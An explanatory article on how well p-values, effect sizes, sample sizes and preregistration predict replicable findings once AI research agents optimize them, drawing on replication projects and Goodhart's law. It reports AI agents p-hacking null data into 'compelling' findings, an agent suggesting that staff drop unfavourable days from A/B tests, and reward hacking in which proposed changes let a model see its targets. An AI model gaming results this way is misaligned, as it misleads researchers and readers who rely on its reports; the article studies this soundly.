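# Whether p-values, effect sizes, sample sizes and preregistration still signal reliable findings when AI agents optimize research

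## What the four signs measure, and what optimizing them means

Most people who use research cannot rerun the studies they rely on, so they judge a finding partly by features of the paper they can check quickly: the p-value, the effect size, the sample size, and whether the researchers preregistered the study, meaning they publicly recorded their plan beforehand. These features are useful signs of reliability only to the extent that they appear more often on findings that hold up than on findings that don't. In research by humans, they do to some extent. AI systems can now run the analyses, choose which results to report and write the papers, often for people who score them on how good the results look. How useful the signs are for papers produced this way is an open question.

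In an invented study, a team randomly assigns 30 adults to four weeks of memory training and another 30 to no training, then asks everyone to recall a list of 40 words. The trained group recalls 3 more words on average, and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) within each group is 5.5 words. The abstract gives n = 60, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations, p = 0.04, and a link to a registration.

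### The four signs

The sample size is the 60 people. The effect size is the 3 words, or 0.55 standard deviations in standardized units that allow comparison with other studies. *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, written by Wasserstein and Lazar and approved by the American Statistical Association in 2016, defines the p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Here the model is that training does nothing and that the scores behave as the test assumes. If so, chance alone would produce a gap of 3 words or more, in either direction, in about 4% of such studies. This does not mean there is a 4% chance that the training is useless, a reading the statement rules out. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if p is at or below 0.05.

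When no effect exists and the test suits the data, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so one study in twenty reaches significance by chance. When an effect does exist, small p-values are more common, to a degree that depends on statistical power, the probability that a study detects a true effect of a given size. *Meaningful Associations Redux* gives a power of only 0.48 for a study with 30 people per group and a medium-sized true effect (half a standard deviation). Dividing 0.48 by the false-alarm rate of 0.05 gives a likelihood ratio of nearly 10, which means a significant result is about ten times as likely when an effect of that size exists as when there is no effect. At a ratio of 1, significance would be no evidence of an effect. If the true effect were 0.2 standard deviations, power would fall to about 0.12 and the ratio to 2.4.

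What a reader should then believe also depends on how many of the hypotheses under test were true to begin with. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* has the standard formula for the share of significant results that reflect real effects:

share = (power × R) / (power × R + α)

R is the odds that a tested effect is real, and α is the significance threshold. Suppose one hypothesis in five is true, so that R is 0.25. About 71% of significant results are then real at a power of 0.48, compared with about 38% at a power of 0.12. A large sample counts as a sign in its own right mainly because it averages out noise and so raises power. Three hundred people per group would raise the power to detect the 0.2 effect from 0.12 to about 0.69.

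Effect size is harder to interpret than the other signs. Large true effects are easier to detect, and a small design flaw is less likely to produce a large effect, so a large effect should suggest a reliable finding. But readers see only the estimated effect, which can be far from the true one in a small study. With 30 people per group, a difference must be at least about 0.52 standard deviations to reach significance. If the true effect is 0.2, every significant result in the right direction overstates it by a factor of at least 2.5. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* warns against finding a significant result more impressive because it came from a weak study. Nosek, Hardwicke and colleagues (2022) point out in *Replicability, Robustness, and Reproducibility in Psychological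 Science* that large observed effects can be a sign of overestimates or false positives where samples are small and journals favour positive results.

For a given test, any two of these three numbers also fix the third. With 300 people per group, for example, a difference of just 0.17 standard deviations would give the same p = 0.04. So a good p-value, effect size and sample size in the same paper are not three separate pieces of evidence.

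Preregistration is a dated public record of the hypotheses and planned analyses, which researchers are meant to file before they see the data. A result of p = 0.04 has its intended meaning only if the team would have reported this comparison whatever the data showed. The team might instead have measured recall a week later, dropped the volunteers who skipped sessions, or adjusted for age. Each complete set of such choices is a specification, and p-hacking means trying several specifications, or changing them after seeing results, and reporting those that reach significance. Wasserstein and Lazar note that even without a long list of tests, choosing what to present based on the results does the same damage if the reader doesn't know about the choice. Fixing the plan in advance removes most of that freedom, and also leaves a record of studies that were never published. But a hurried reader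 may see the link to a preregistration and not take the time to compare the plan with the paper.

### What it means for a finding to hold up

This phrase covers three different checks, and researchers have used their names loosely. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) sets out the usage that most of the field is converging on. Reproduction means running the same analysis on the same data. For the memory study, someone would download the 60 scores, repeat the test and see whether p comes out at 0.04. Even this simple check can fail, and Nosek and colleagues cite a project that reproduced only 70% of 232 published findings. A finding is robust if it survives other defensible analyses of the same data, such as the one that adjusts for age. Replication tests the claim on new data, here with new volunteers.

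A result can pass one check and fail another. A chance result is perfectly reproducible, because the same analysis of the same 60 scores always gives the same answer, and it may well be robust too. Only new data are likely to show that it was due to chance.

Repeating a study doesn't reveal a bias that every repetition shares. Suppose the training software happened to use many of the words on the final test. Trained volunteers would then do better in every repetition, in any laboratory, with arbitrarily small p-values, even if their memories were no better than before. Nosek and colleagues note that a finding can be reproducible, robust and replicable and still be invalid.

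AI could make such shared errors more common. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models a market in which papers written with the same AI share its errors, and readers can ignore a paper, spend resources verifying it, or trust it without checking. In the model, once the share of AI-written papers passes a certain threshold, those errors determine the consensus of the literature. This is only a theoretical result, but it seems reasonable to assume that papers written with the same AI share errors. That assumption implies that ten agreeing papers from one AI system should count for much less than ten from separate laboratories.

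### Research agents

A research agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of research by itself, such as writing and running the analysis code and drafting the paper. Current agents use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count a system as an agent if it chooses its next action within at least one stage of the research, which excludes systems that a human prompts at every step. Coding agents, which write and run code on the user's computer, are the kind that most empirical researchers have come across.

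The best figures on their use come from *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists conducted in February and March 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Of the respondents, 81% had used AI in their research, and 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. That second share ranged from 39% among economists to 4% among education researchers. Anthropic recruited people by offering access to its product, so the sample probably overrepresents those curious about such tools. But the share is likely to be higher now, since the figures are most of a year old and estimated yearly spending on AI coding tools had reached $34 billion by September 2026, up from about $4.4 billion in 2025.

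### Three routes to optimization

Within a single study, an agent given the 60 memory scores and asked for an interesting result can try dozens of specifications in the time a human analyst needs for one. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported significant p-values between 54% and 98% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 5% for a test fixed in advance. Even at 54%, the likelihood ratio of a significant result cannot exceed 1.9. This doesn't require an intention to deceive because, as Gunsilius and colleagues explain, an agent that looks at the data and then revises its analysis has already let the data choose the test.

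The pressure can also come from the user. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff run A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different customers. The staff wanted positive results, and in some sessions the agent suggested ways to get them, such as removing data from unfavourable days.

Selection can also happen after the agents have finished, when a person or a program picks among many complete studies, each of which may be sound. If a laboratory's agents run 400 studies of treatments that do nothing, preregister each one and follow every plan exactly, about 20 will reach significance at the 0.05 level. If the laboratory publishes only those 20, each paper will have a small p-value and a truthful registration, and readers can detect the problem only by finding the other 380 registrations. Human science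 has a similar problem because journals prefer positive results, but the cost of running studies has limited how many there are to select from. That limit is weakening. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that The AI Scientist, an early system that wrote machine learning papers from idea to manuscript, produced hundreds of them in a week.

Trying many ideas and keeping the best is often a sensible way to find good ones. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models propose ways of training a small model to solve mathematics problems, and ran 50 ideas from each. The best idea from Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached 60.4% accuracy, against a baseline of 48.0%. Luck probably accounts for little of that gap, but it accounts for some, because each idea was scored by its highest accuracy at any point in training, which makes the winning score a maximum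 over both ideas and training time. Readers can allow for this only if they know how many attempts there were. Ding and colleagues therefore argue that every automated research system should disclose its rule for selecting results. Of the 24 working systems they examined, 83% released code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

The remaining route is training, which acts before any study begins. Developers improve language models by rewarding some outputs over others. If the reward goes to results that carry a sign of reliability, the model learns to produce the sign by any means the training allows. *CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is an early and unusually pure example. One model wrote three drafts of a machine learning paper, a second model scored them as a peer reviewer would, and training pushed the writer towards the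 highest-scoring draft and away from the lowest. To save time, Weng and colleagues had the writer make up its experimental results, as they disclosed, so the numbers in those drafts could raise the score only by looking good to the reviewer. The finished model's papers averaged 5.36 from the simulated reviewer, slightly above the 5.24 for human preprints.

Si and colleagues also trained a model on a reward, but theirs came from running each proposed idea and measuring its performance, so it depended on whether the idea worked. Training raised the average score but not the best score, and the model settled on a few simple ideas. An agent that p-hacks by searching has a log of discarded specifications that an auditor might read, whereas a model trained to write impressive results may leave no discarded alternatives in the study.

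### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal. Which form applies depends on how often the measure is wildly wrong. If one paper in a thousand owes its extreme numbers to a bug or a fabrication, a reader who picks only the papers with the most extreme numbers will get mostly bugs and fabrications, and would do better to pick at random.

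*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimization causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and distinguishes four variants.

The regressional variant occurs whenever a measure is imperfect. If the measure equals the goal plus noise, selecting for high values of the measure also selects for high values of the noise. *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry* reports an example from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. In samples of 30, 98.6% of the features that reached significance had effects more than five times as large as in the full dataset. This problem affects every measure to some degree, but new data correct it because the noise does not repeat.

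In the extremal variant, optimization pushes the measure into a range where the old relationship no longer applies. Sample size is a likely example. Increasing a sample from 60 people to 600 mostly reduces noise. With a million people per group, a difference of 0.003 standard deviations is statistically significant, and a slight flaw in how the groups were formed can produce a difference that large. An agent that searches huge administrative databases for small p-values will find many, and they will track flaws in the databases at least as well as they track real effects.

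The causal variant occurs when someone raises the measure in a way that does not advance the goal. For example, duplicating every row of the memory data would make 60 people look like 120 and cut the p-value from 0.04 to about 0.003, without adding any information about memory. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) gives a milder example, in which changing a paper's rhetoric but not its content can change the score that AI reviewers give it.

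In the adversarial variant, a second party with its own aims knows which measure the judge will use. In 2024, the machine learning conference NeurIPS tested an AI assistant that checked papers against a list of good practices. Compliance improved, but authors could also satisfy the assistant with fabricated justifications. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) treats this result as a warning about all signals that take little effort to produce. Replication helps less here than against noise, because an author who knows that only the checklist counts has no reason to run a study that would replicate.

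### Reward hacking

Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system under training or evaluation raises its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the term for both tampering with the test environment and neglecting whatever the test leaves out, neither of which requires malice. Si and colleagues found a clear case while building their system. They scored language models on how well they predicted the next piece of text, and several times the AI's proposed changes let the model see the text it was supposed to predict, which improved the score without teaching the model anything useful. They fixed this by locking the evaluation settings and making the model predict one piece at a time.

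It is harder to say what counts as reward hacking in a whole research paper. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) applies the term to a paper that wins a high score by deceiving its judge about a marketable but unsupported result. The study covered only two research projects, and its reviewers found no significant case when they checked the agents' code and raw model calls. The agents started with more marketable claims but abandoned them for negative results, which surprised the reviewers. Some of their collaborators thought that settling on a negative result so early was itself close to reward hacking.

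## Replication projects: how well the signs predict human findings

In a replication project, researchers repeat a set of published studies with new data and count how many findings hold up. They can then compare the results with the numbers in the original papers to see how well each sign predicted which human findings would replicate. This is the baseline for judging papers by AI agents. If a sign predicted little in human research, agents cannot make it much less useful.

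### How many findings replicate

The broadest project so far is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which the US defence research agency DARPA funded to find better ways of judging research claims. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the project's replications of 274 claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals, in fields from psychology to finance. Each replication team wrote its plan in advance, had it peer reviewed (by an original author among others, if one agreed) and preregistered it. A replication succeeded if its result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original. By that criterion, 49.3% of the papers replicated.

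The replication success rate depends on the criterion, and ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across the thirteen that Tyner and colleagues applied. The highest rate comes from pooling the original and new data, which makes success more likely because every original result was positive.

The median effect also shrank, from a correlation coefficient of 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications. A coefficient of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one, and its square is the share of the variation in one variable that goes with the other. A typical effect therefore accounted for about 6% of the variation in the original papers and 1% in the replications.

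Many of the failed replications in SCORE may have tested real effects that are much smaller than the original papers reported. The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect an effect of the original size. But with the median replication sample of 545, a true correlation of 0.10 would reach significance only about 65% of the time, and with the median original sample of 206, about 30% of the time. A failed replication is therefore good evidence that the original paper overstated the effect, but much weaker evidence that there is no effect.

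SCORE drew 1,500 eligible papers at random, but teams then chose studies they had the money and expertise to repeat, so the 164 they completed are not quite a random sample. It's hard to say whether studies that are expensive to repeat are more or less reliable than the rest. A paper's field did little to predict whether its findings would replicate. Success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but chance could easily produce that spread with so few papers per field.

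### What a p-value predicts

Tyner and colleagues did not analyse which features of the original papers were associated with successful replication. The best-known breakdown by p-value comes from the 2015 paper *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, for which the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 psychology studies from 2008. Of these, 97 had originally reported significant results, and just over a third of those replicated.

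| Original p-value | Replicated |
|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | 20 of 32 (63%) |
| 0.001 to 0.02 | 6 of 31 (19%) |
| 0.02 to 0.04 | 6 of 23 (26%) |
| Above 0.04 | 2 of 11 (18%) |

A p-value below 0.001 was about three times as common among findings that replicated as among those that failed to replicate. If replication is treated as a proxy for truth, this is a likelihood ratio of about 3. Above 0.001, the p-value made no visible difference to whether a finding replicated, though the groups are small.

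Ulrich Schimmack's newer analysis for Replication Index, *Heterogeneity in the Replicability of Psychological and Social Sciences*, points the same way. It pools 222 significant findings from the 2015 project and SCORE and sorts them by z-value, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (the typical size of its chance error). A z-value of 1.96 corresponds to p = 0.05, and a z-value of 6 to a p-value of about two in a billion. Of the 36 findings with z-values above 6, 27 replicated (75%), compared with roughly 37% of the others. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 4.

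Some of the nine failures may not be evidence against the original papers. One original study looked at plumbing firms that chose names starting with "A" or a number to come first in the Yellow Pages, but by the time of the replication in 2020, customers were searching on Google. Schimmack had two language models rate how closely each replication matched its original, and 21 of the 24 replications rated as close matches succeeded. However, the models rated reports of finished replications, so the outcomes may have influenced the ratings.

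These projects contain too few findings to give a success rate for each p-value, so Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimate one with a model. They ask how likely a finding with a given p-value is to reach significance again, in the same direction, in a new study of the same size. The answer depends on how large true effects tend to be in that field:

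r(p) = ∫ S(z) f(c − z) π(z) dz ÷ ∫ f(c − z) π(z) dz

Here z is the true effect in units of the study's standard error, and π(z) describes how common each value of z is in the field. The observed z-value is c, and f is the bell curve of random error, so f(c − z) measures how well a true effect of z fits the observed result. S(z) is the probability that a repeat of the study succeeds if the true effect is z. The formula averages this probability over the true effects that could have produced the p-value, giving more weight to those that are common and fit the data.

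Suppose the true values of z in some field follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and a study reports z = 1.96, or p = 0.05. Because small effects are more common than large ones, the best guess for the true value is 0.98, half the observed one. A repeat of the same size would succeed about 21% of the time.

Vu and Faridani's estimates for real fields are similar. They estimated how large true effects are from the original results in three replication projects, correcting for journals' preference for significant results.

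| Field | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.005 | p-value needed for an 80% chance | Original findings that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental economics | 25% | 40% | 46% | 0.00006 | 17% |
| Psychology | 22% | 37% | 44% | 0.00005 | 10% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 10% | 23% | 33% | 0.0001 | 33% |

The memory-training study from the previous section, with p = 0.04, would have roughly a one in four chance of replicating with the same sample size. The conventional threshold of 0.05 also matters less than its use suggests, because a result with p = 0.05 is only 3 to 6 percentage points more likely to replicate than one with p = 0.10.

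Vu and Faridani find that these probabilities don't depend on publication bias. If journals look only at the p-value, they may publish many or few of the studies with p = 0.05, but the mix of true effects among those studies stays the same. This holds only if each p-value comes from an analysis that the researchers would have run whatever the data looked like. Vu and Faridani also consider researchers who nudge a p-value from 0.06 to 0.049, and find that this hardly matters because findings at the two values replicate almost equally often. Their model does not cover a shift from 0.5 to 0.01, which an agent can produce by trying hundreds of specifications.

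Researchers disagree about whether low power is enough to explain the replication failures in human research. Vu and Faridani conclude that it is, because their model leaves out p-hacking and its predictions still matched the average outcomes of 70 replications. Schimmack used a different method to correct for selection and estimated that 68% of the 222 findings he examined should have replicated in studies of the original size. Only about 42% did, although the replications were often larger. He infers that the true effects were smaller in the replications than in the original studies, but p-hacking in the original papers could produce much the same gap. If he is right, p-values in human papers already overstate the evidence by more than chance and selective publication can explain.

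### Direction and replication

Van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026) argue in *A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism* that significant results are much better at showing whether an effect is positive or negative than at predicting another significant result. In the illustrative field, a finding with p = 0.05 has the right direction about 92% of the time, even though a repeat would succeed only 21% of the time. They measure a study's quality by its signal-to-noise ratio, the true effect divided by the standard error (the z in the formula above). A typical true effect in that field is too small for a study of that size to detect reliably, but it still makes the estimate more likely to fall on the correct side of zero.

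SCORE gives some reason for caution about this, because in 9.7% of its papers the replication found a significant result with the opposite pattern. In the illustrative field, this should happen in only about 1% of replications, even if their samples exceeded the originals by as much as SCORE's did. Perhaps some effects differ between places and periods, so a result can have the right direction for the people in the original study but the wrong one for the people a reader cares about. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study that used President Obama as its stimulus, where a replicator must decide whether to use Obama again or the current president.

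A significant estimate is also much weaker evidence of an effect's direction when the effect is tiny, as many are in some fields. Vu and Faridani call an effect near-null if a study of the same size would have less than a 5% chance of detecting it in the right direction. They estimate that 16% of findings with p = 0.05 in experimental economics are near-null, compared with 76% in the sample from *Nature* and *Science*.

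### Effect size and sample size

Effects that are larger in the original study tend to be larger in the replication too. In SCORE, original and replication effect sizes had a rank correlation of 0.43, so the order of the original effects somewhat predicted the order of the replication effects, even though the original sizes were badly inflated. In the 2015 psychology project, larger original effects were also more likely to replicate, with a correlation of about 0.3.

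Sample size was a worse predictor in that project. Its correlation with replication success was about −0.15, so studies with more participants replicated slightly less often. This doesn't mean that adding participants makes a study less reliable, because comparing sample sizes across studies with such different designs partly compares their topics. Half of the findings from cognitive psychology replicated, compared with a quarter of those from social psychology, and cognitive psychologists often test a few people on many trials each. Researchers who expect a small effect also tend to recruit more people.

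Sample size looks more useful in Vu and Faridani's comparison of whole literatures. At p = 0.05, they estimate a 34% chance of replication for randomized trials in economics and 43% to 50% for studies that look for natural experiments in existing data, compared with 25% for laboratory experiments in economics. They attribute most of the difference to larger samples. But the figures for trials and natural experiments come only from their model and have not been checked against actual replications. The estimates also describe the chance of getting a significant result again, and a biased method applied to a large database will keep producing the same wrong result.

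### Forecasts from the paper alone

Several weak signs might still predict well in combination. Altmejd and colleagues tested this in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (2019), using 131 replications from four projects in psychology and economics. They trained a machine learning model to predict whether a study would replicate from features that are easy to look up. These included the original study's p-value, effect size and sample size, facts about its authors, and whether the claim was about a simple effect or an interaction (where one effect depends on another variable). In cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and predicting the rest, the model was right 70% of the time, with an AUC of 0.77.

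The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a model ranks findings. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen finding that replicated than to a randomly chosen one that failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, the AUC doesn't depend on the cutoff for predicting replication or on what share of findings replicated.

Altmejd and colleagues also registered predictions for 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* before the replication results were known. Their model got 15 of the 21 right (71%). Thirteen of the experiments replicated, so predicting success every time would have got 13 right. The most useful features for prediction included sample size, effect size and whether the claim concerned an interaction.

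In *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence* (2020), Yang, Youyou and Uzzi compared how well a paper's text and its reported statistics predict replication. They turned the text of psychology papers into numbers that reflect how words are used together, and trained a model on papers whose replication results they knew. The model was more accurate when trained on the text than on the statistics. They found no sign that it relied on the topic or on persuasive language, but could not say in simple terms what it had picked up. Perhaps careful researchers describe their methods differently. If so, the wording predicts replication only as long as careless researchers don't write the same way, and a language model can imitate the careful researchers' style for them.

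Newer results are less favourable. Three teams built automated systems for SCORE to predict which claims would replicate, and one system ran prediction markets with software bots as traders. None of the three could predict replication consistently, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). This is probably partly because SCORE covers many more fields and methods than the laboratory experiments in the earlier work.

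Human experts did better. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) compared two ways of collecting forecasts for 3,000 papers. In one, participants answered surveys with rewards for accuracy and traded on a prediction market. In the other, small groups discussed each claim before giving their estimates. Both methods had a median AUC of 0.76. The Center for Open Science reports that the experts were right about three times in four, but that figure comes from the best-performing measure for each method. Median accuracy was 73% for the markets and 68% for the groups. Mody and colleagues could check the forecasts against only 37 replications, so these accuracy figures have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Forecasts like these could help a funder decide which findings to test first, but they are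 too weak to replace the test because about three in ten were wrong.

Another measure, the Brier score, also accounts for how confident each forecast was. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score most. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the finding replicates and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

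Vu and Faridani's formula, which uses only the p-value, predicted about as well as prediction markets on the 70 replications that had market forecasts. Its Brier score was 0.216, against 0.220 for the markets (lower is better). The difference is too small to show that the formula is better, but reading the whole paper seems to have added little, on average, to what experts could have predicted from the p-value alone. Neither method predicted well. Both scored 0.243 in psychology, and someone who knew only that 40% of a field's findings replicate could score 0.24 by predicting 40% every time.

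In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) found that across the whole of SCORE, replication outcomes had a median correlation of 0.23 with the human and machine forecasts. Other possible indicators of credibility had a median absolute correlation of 0.08 with the outcomes of replication, reproduction and robustness checks, although the strongest reached 0.55. If half of all findings replicate and half of all papers have a given sign, a correlation of 0.08 means that 54% of papers with the sign replicate, compared with 46% of those without it, which is a likelihood ratio of less than 1.2.

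### Reproduction and robustness

SCORE also attempted reproductions, which rerun the original analysis on the original data. Data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. The Center for Open Science reports that 74% of the 143 papers tested reproduced at least approximately and 54% precisely. These figures were 91% and 77% when authors had shared both data and code, but 38% and 11% when the team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

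Shared data and code are therefore a useful sign that the reported numbers are correct, but they may be only weak evidence that the finding holds for people outside the study. In Abatayo and colleagues' figures, economics had nearly the highest reproduction rate of any field (70%) and the lowest replication rate (43%), while education had the lowest reproduction rate (25%) and the highest replication rate (63%). These estimates are uncertain, but the correlations between the three kinds of check were also weak across all fields, ranging from −0.23 to 0.30.

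To test robustness, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers, choosing their own methods to answer the original question. The Center for Open Science reports that only 34% of the reanalyses gave an effect within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. For the memory study, whose effect was 0.55, that would mean an estimate between 0.50 and 0.60. Another 23% came within 0.20. The conclusions agreed more often than the effect sizes did. Of the reanalyses, 74% supported the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or an unclear one, and 2% found the opposite effect.

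These analysts had no stake in the answer, so their disagreement shows how much the choice between defensible specifications alone can change the result. An author who wants a larger effect can pick from the same range of results.

### Whether preregistered findings replicate more often

SCORE provides little evidence about preregistration, because few social scientists preregistered their studies between 2009 and 2018. The replications were preregistered and found much smaller effects than the original papers, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preregistration, because only the original findings were selected for being positive.

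For a time, the best evidence seemed to be *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, which Protzko and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023. Four laboratories produced 16 new findings using preregistration, large samples and open methods, then tried to replicate one another's results. The Amsterdam psychology magazine Spiegeloog reported at the time that 86% of the replications succeeded and that the effects averaged 97% of their original size. Protzko and colleagues credited the rigorous practices.

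The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after the researchers Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer raised concerns. The paper stated that its analyses were preregistered, but while the individual experiments were preregistered, the analysis behind the claim in the title was not. The editors also concluded that the authors had misstated what the project was designed to test, had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data, and had reported their data and analyses incompletely. The authors accepted the retraction because of the incorrect statement about preregistration but disputed the other criticisms.

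The retraction doesn't show that the 16 findings were false or that preregistration fails. Even without these problems, the study could not have shown that preregistration was responsible, because every laboratory used the whole set of practices and there was no comparison group. There is therefore little direct evidence that preregistered findings replicate more often, and the case for preregistration rests mainly on how it changes what researchers report, which can be checked in registry records. The episode also shows that the word "preregistered" can be a weak sign, since reviewers and editors at a leading journal accepted the claim even though anyone could have compared it with the public registrations.

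### Authors who were not aiming at the predictors

All of these correlations come from papers that people wrote without capable AI agents, mostly before anyone had built a model to predict replication. Many authors wanted a p-value below 0.05, and the bunching of published p-values just under that threshold suggests that some worked to get one. But journals rarely gave extra credit for reaching 0.0001, and authors gained nothing by raising a predicted replication score like Altmejd and colleagues'. The strongest predictors of replication in human research may have stayed informative partly because nobody was optimizing for them.

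In the 2015 project, the useful dividing line for p-values was 0.001. Reaching it by luck takes about a thousand independent tests of effects that don't exist. That was far too much work for a psychologist in 2008, so a p-value that small usually reflected a real effect. An agent can run a thousand analyses easily. If readers responded by trusting only p-values below 0.001, they would be relying on a 63% replication rate measured when almost nobody ran that many tests.

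Other predictors would be even easier to manipulate. If a journal screened submissions with a model that gives interaction effects lower scores, an agent could present an interaction as a simple effect within one subgroup, without changing the data or the chance that the result replicates. If the model scored the paper's wording, the agent could rewrite the paper until the score rose. No replication project has tested whether its predictors still correlate with replication when authors respond to them in this way.

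## Journal and registry records: what happened when people aimed at the signs

Journal and study registry records are the closest thing to such a test. Researchers have known for decades that journals prefer p-values below 0.05, and more recently that journals and funders look for registrations and large samples. Records of what researchers submitted, registered and published show how well each sign still indicated a reliable finding once people were aiming at it.

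### P-values near the threshold

Analysts usually look for p-hacking across many papers with a bunching test, also called a caliper test. They collect the z-values (estimates divided by their standard errors) of each paper's main results and count how many fall in a narrow band just above 1.96, the 5% significance threshold, and how many fall in an equally narrow band just below it. If reporting is honest, the two bands should hold about the same number of results. If the upper band holds 260 results and the lower one 180, then authors have probably pushed some results over the threshold, or someone has left out results that fell short.

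Published papers can't show whether researchers or journals cause the bunching of results just past significance thresholds, because journals may reject the papers that fall short. *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias* (Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, 2023) examined about 20,000 test statistics from manuscripts submitted to the *Journal of Human Resources*, an economics journal that accepts 6% of submissions. The bunching was already present in the initial submissions. Editors tended to reject papers with results just past the 10% threshold without sending them to review, while reviewers were somewhat more favorable to marginally significant results. Overall, accepted and rejected papers had about the same distribution of test statistics. Some researchers had probably revised their papers after rejections elsewhere, so other journals may have contributed to the bunching.

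Brodeur and colleagues also surveyed economists anonymously about their own research practices. Around half said they had at least once reported only some of their outcomes or analyses. About a quarter had changed a hypothesis to fit the results, and a similar share had chosen control variables after looking at the results. In the past five years, roughly 30% had dropped a study or decided not to submit a paper because it found nothing.

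The bunching is less certain than it looks in the histograms, because authors round their numbers. A coefficient of 0.020 with a standard error of 0.010 gives a z-value of exactly 2, but the unrounded value could be anywhere from 1.86 to 2.16. When Brodeur and colleagues replaced the rounded numbers with random values from the possible range, the distribution kept its shape, but most of the formal tests no longer detected p-hacking.

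Uri Simonsohn, a behavioural scientist who helped coin the term p-hacking, objects to ranking fields by trustworthiness according to how much their p-values bunch just below 0.05. *p-hacking fast and slow* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of p-hacking. In the slow kind, someone with 25,000 observations and p = 0.09 might drop 57 of them and try again. The p-value moves only a little each time, so when it finally crosses 0.05 it lands just below. In the fast kind, someone who tested 14 versions of a treatment compares different pairs of them, and the p-value might jump from 0.72 to 0.001. Simonsohn simulated a literature of each kind, and in both the p-hacking raised the false-positive rate from 5% to about 30%. Only slow p-hacking produced bunching, so a bunching test would favour the fast literature even though the two were equally unreliable.

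Fast searches spread the surplus of significant results over all the small p-values instead of piling it up near 0.05, but they can still leave a jump in the distribution of z-values at the significance threshold. Faridani (2025), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, shows that this jump always appears if researchers search further only when their first result is insignificant and report a result either way. The jump is visible only if the failed searches are also published.

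### Reporting the best of every specification

An agent told to find the strongest result can run every specification and report the smallest p-value, instead of stopping once a result is significant. In *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking*, Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2022) find that reporting the smallest p-value shifts the whole distribution of p-values towards zero without creating a hump or a jump. The only tests they studied that could still detect this use upper limits on how many very small p-values honest research can produce.

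Sometimes no test can detect it. In one of Faridani's examples, true effects follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, in units of the standard error. Each researcher runs two analyses with independent errors and reports the larger z-value:

reported z = true effect + the larger of two random errors

In a second hypothetical literature, researchers are honest and each runs one analysis, but the true effects are distributed like the larger of two random errors. The reported z-value is again the sum of one bell-curve variable and the larger of two others, so the histograms are identical. The average true effect is 0 in the first literature and 0.56 in the second, but a reader cannot tell the two apart from their published z-values.

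The same holds for longer searches. If researchers report the largest of k z-values, and any two of them have correlation ρ, the search is undetectable whenever the true effects include an independent bell-curve component with variance s² satisfying

s² ≥ (1 − ρ)(1 − 1/k)

The right-hand side is always below 1, so in the field just described, reporting the best of a thousand analyses would leave no trace. If there were no effect and the analyses were independent, the best of the thousand would have an average z-value of about 3.2, or p ≈ 0.001. Analyses of the same data are usually correlated, which lowers the best z-value. At a correlation of 0.75, it would average about 1.6, but about 35% of searches for a nonexistent effect would still produce a significant result.

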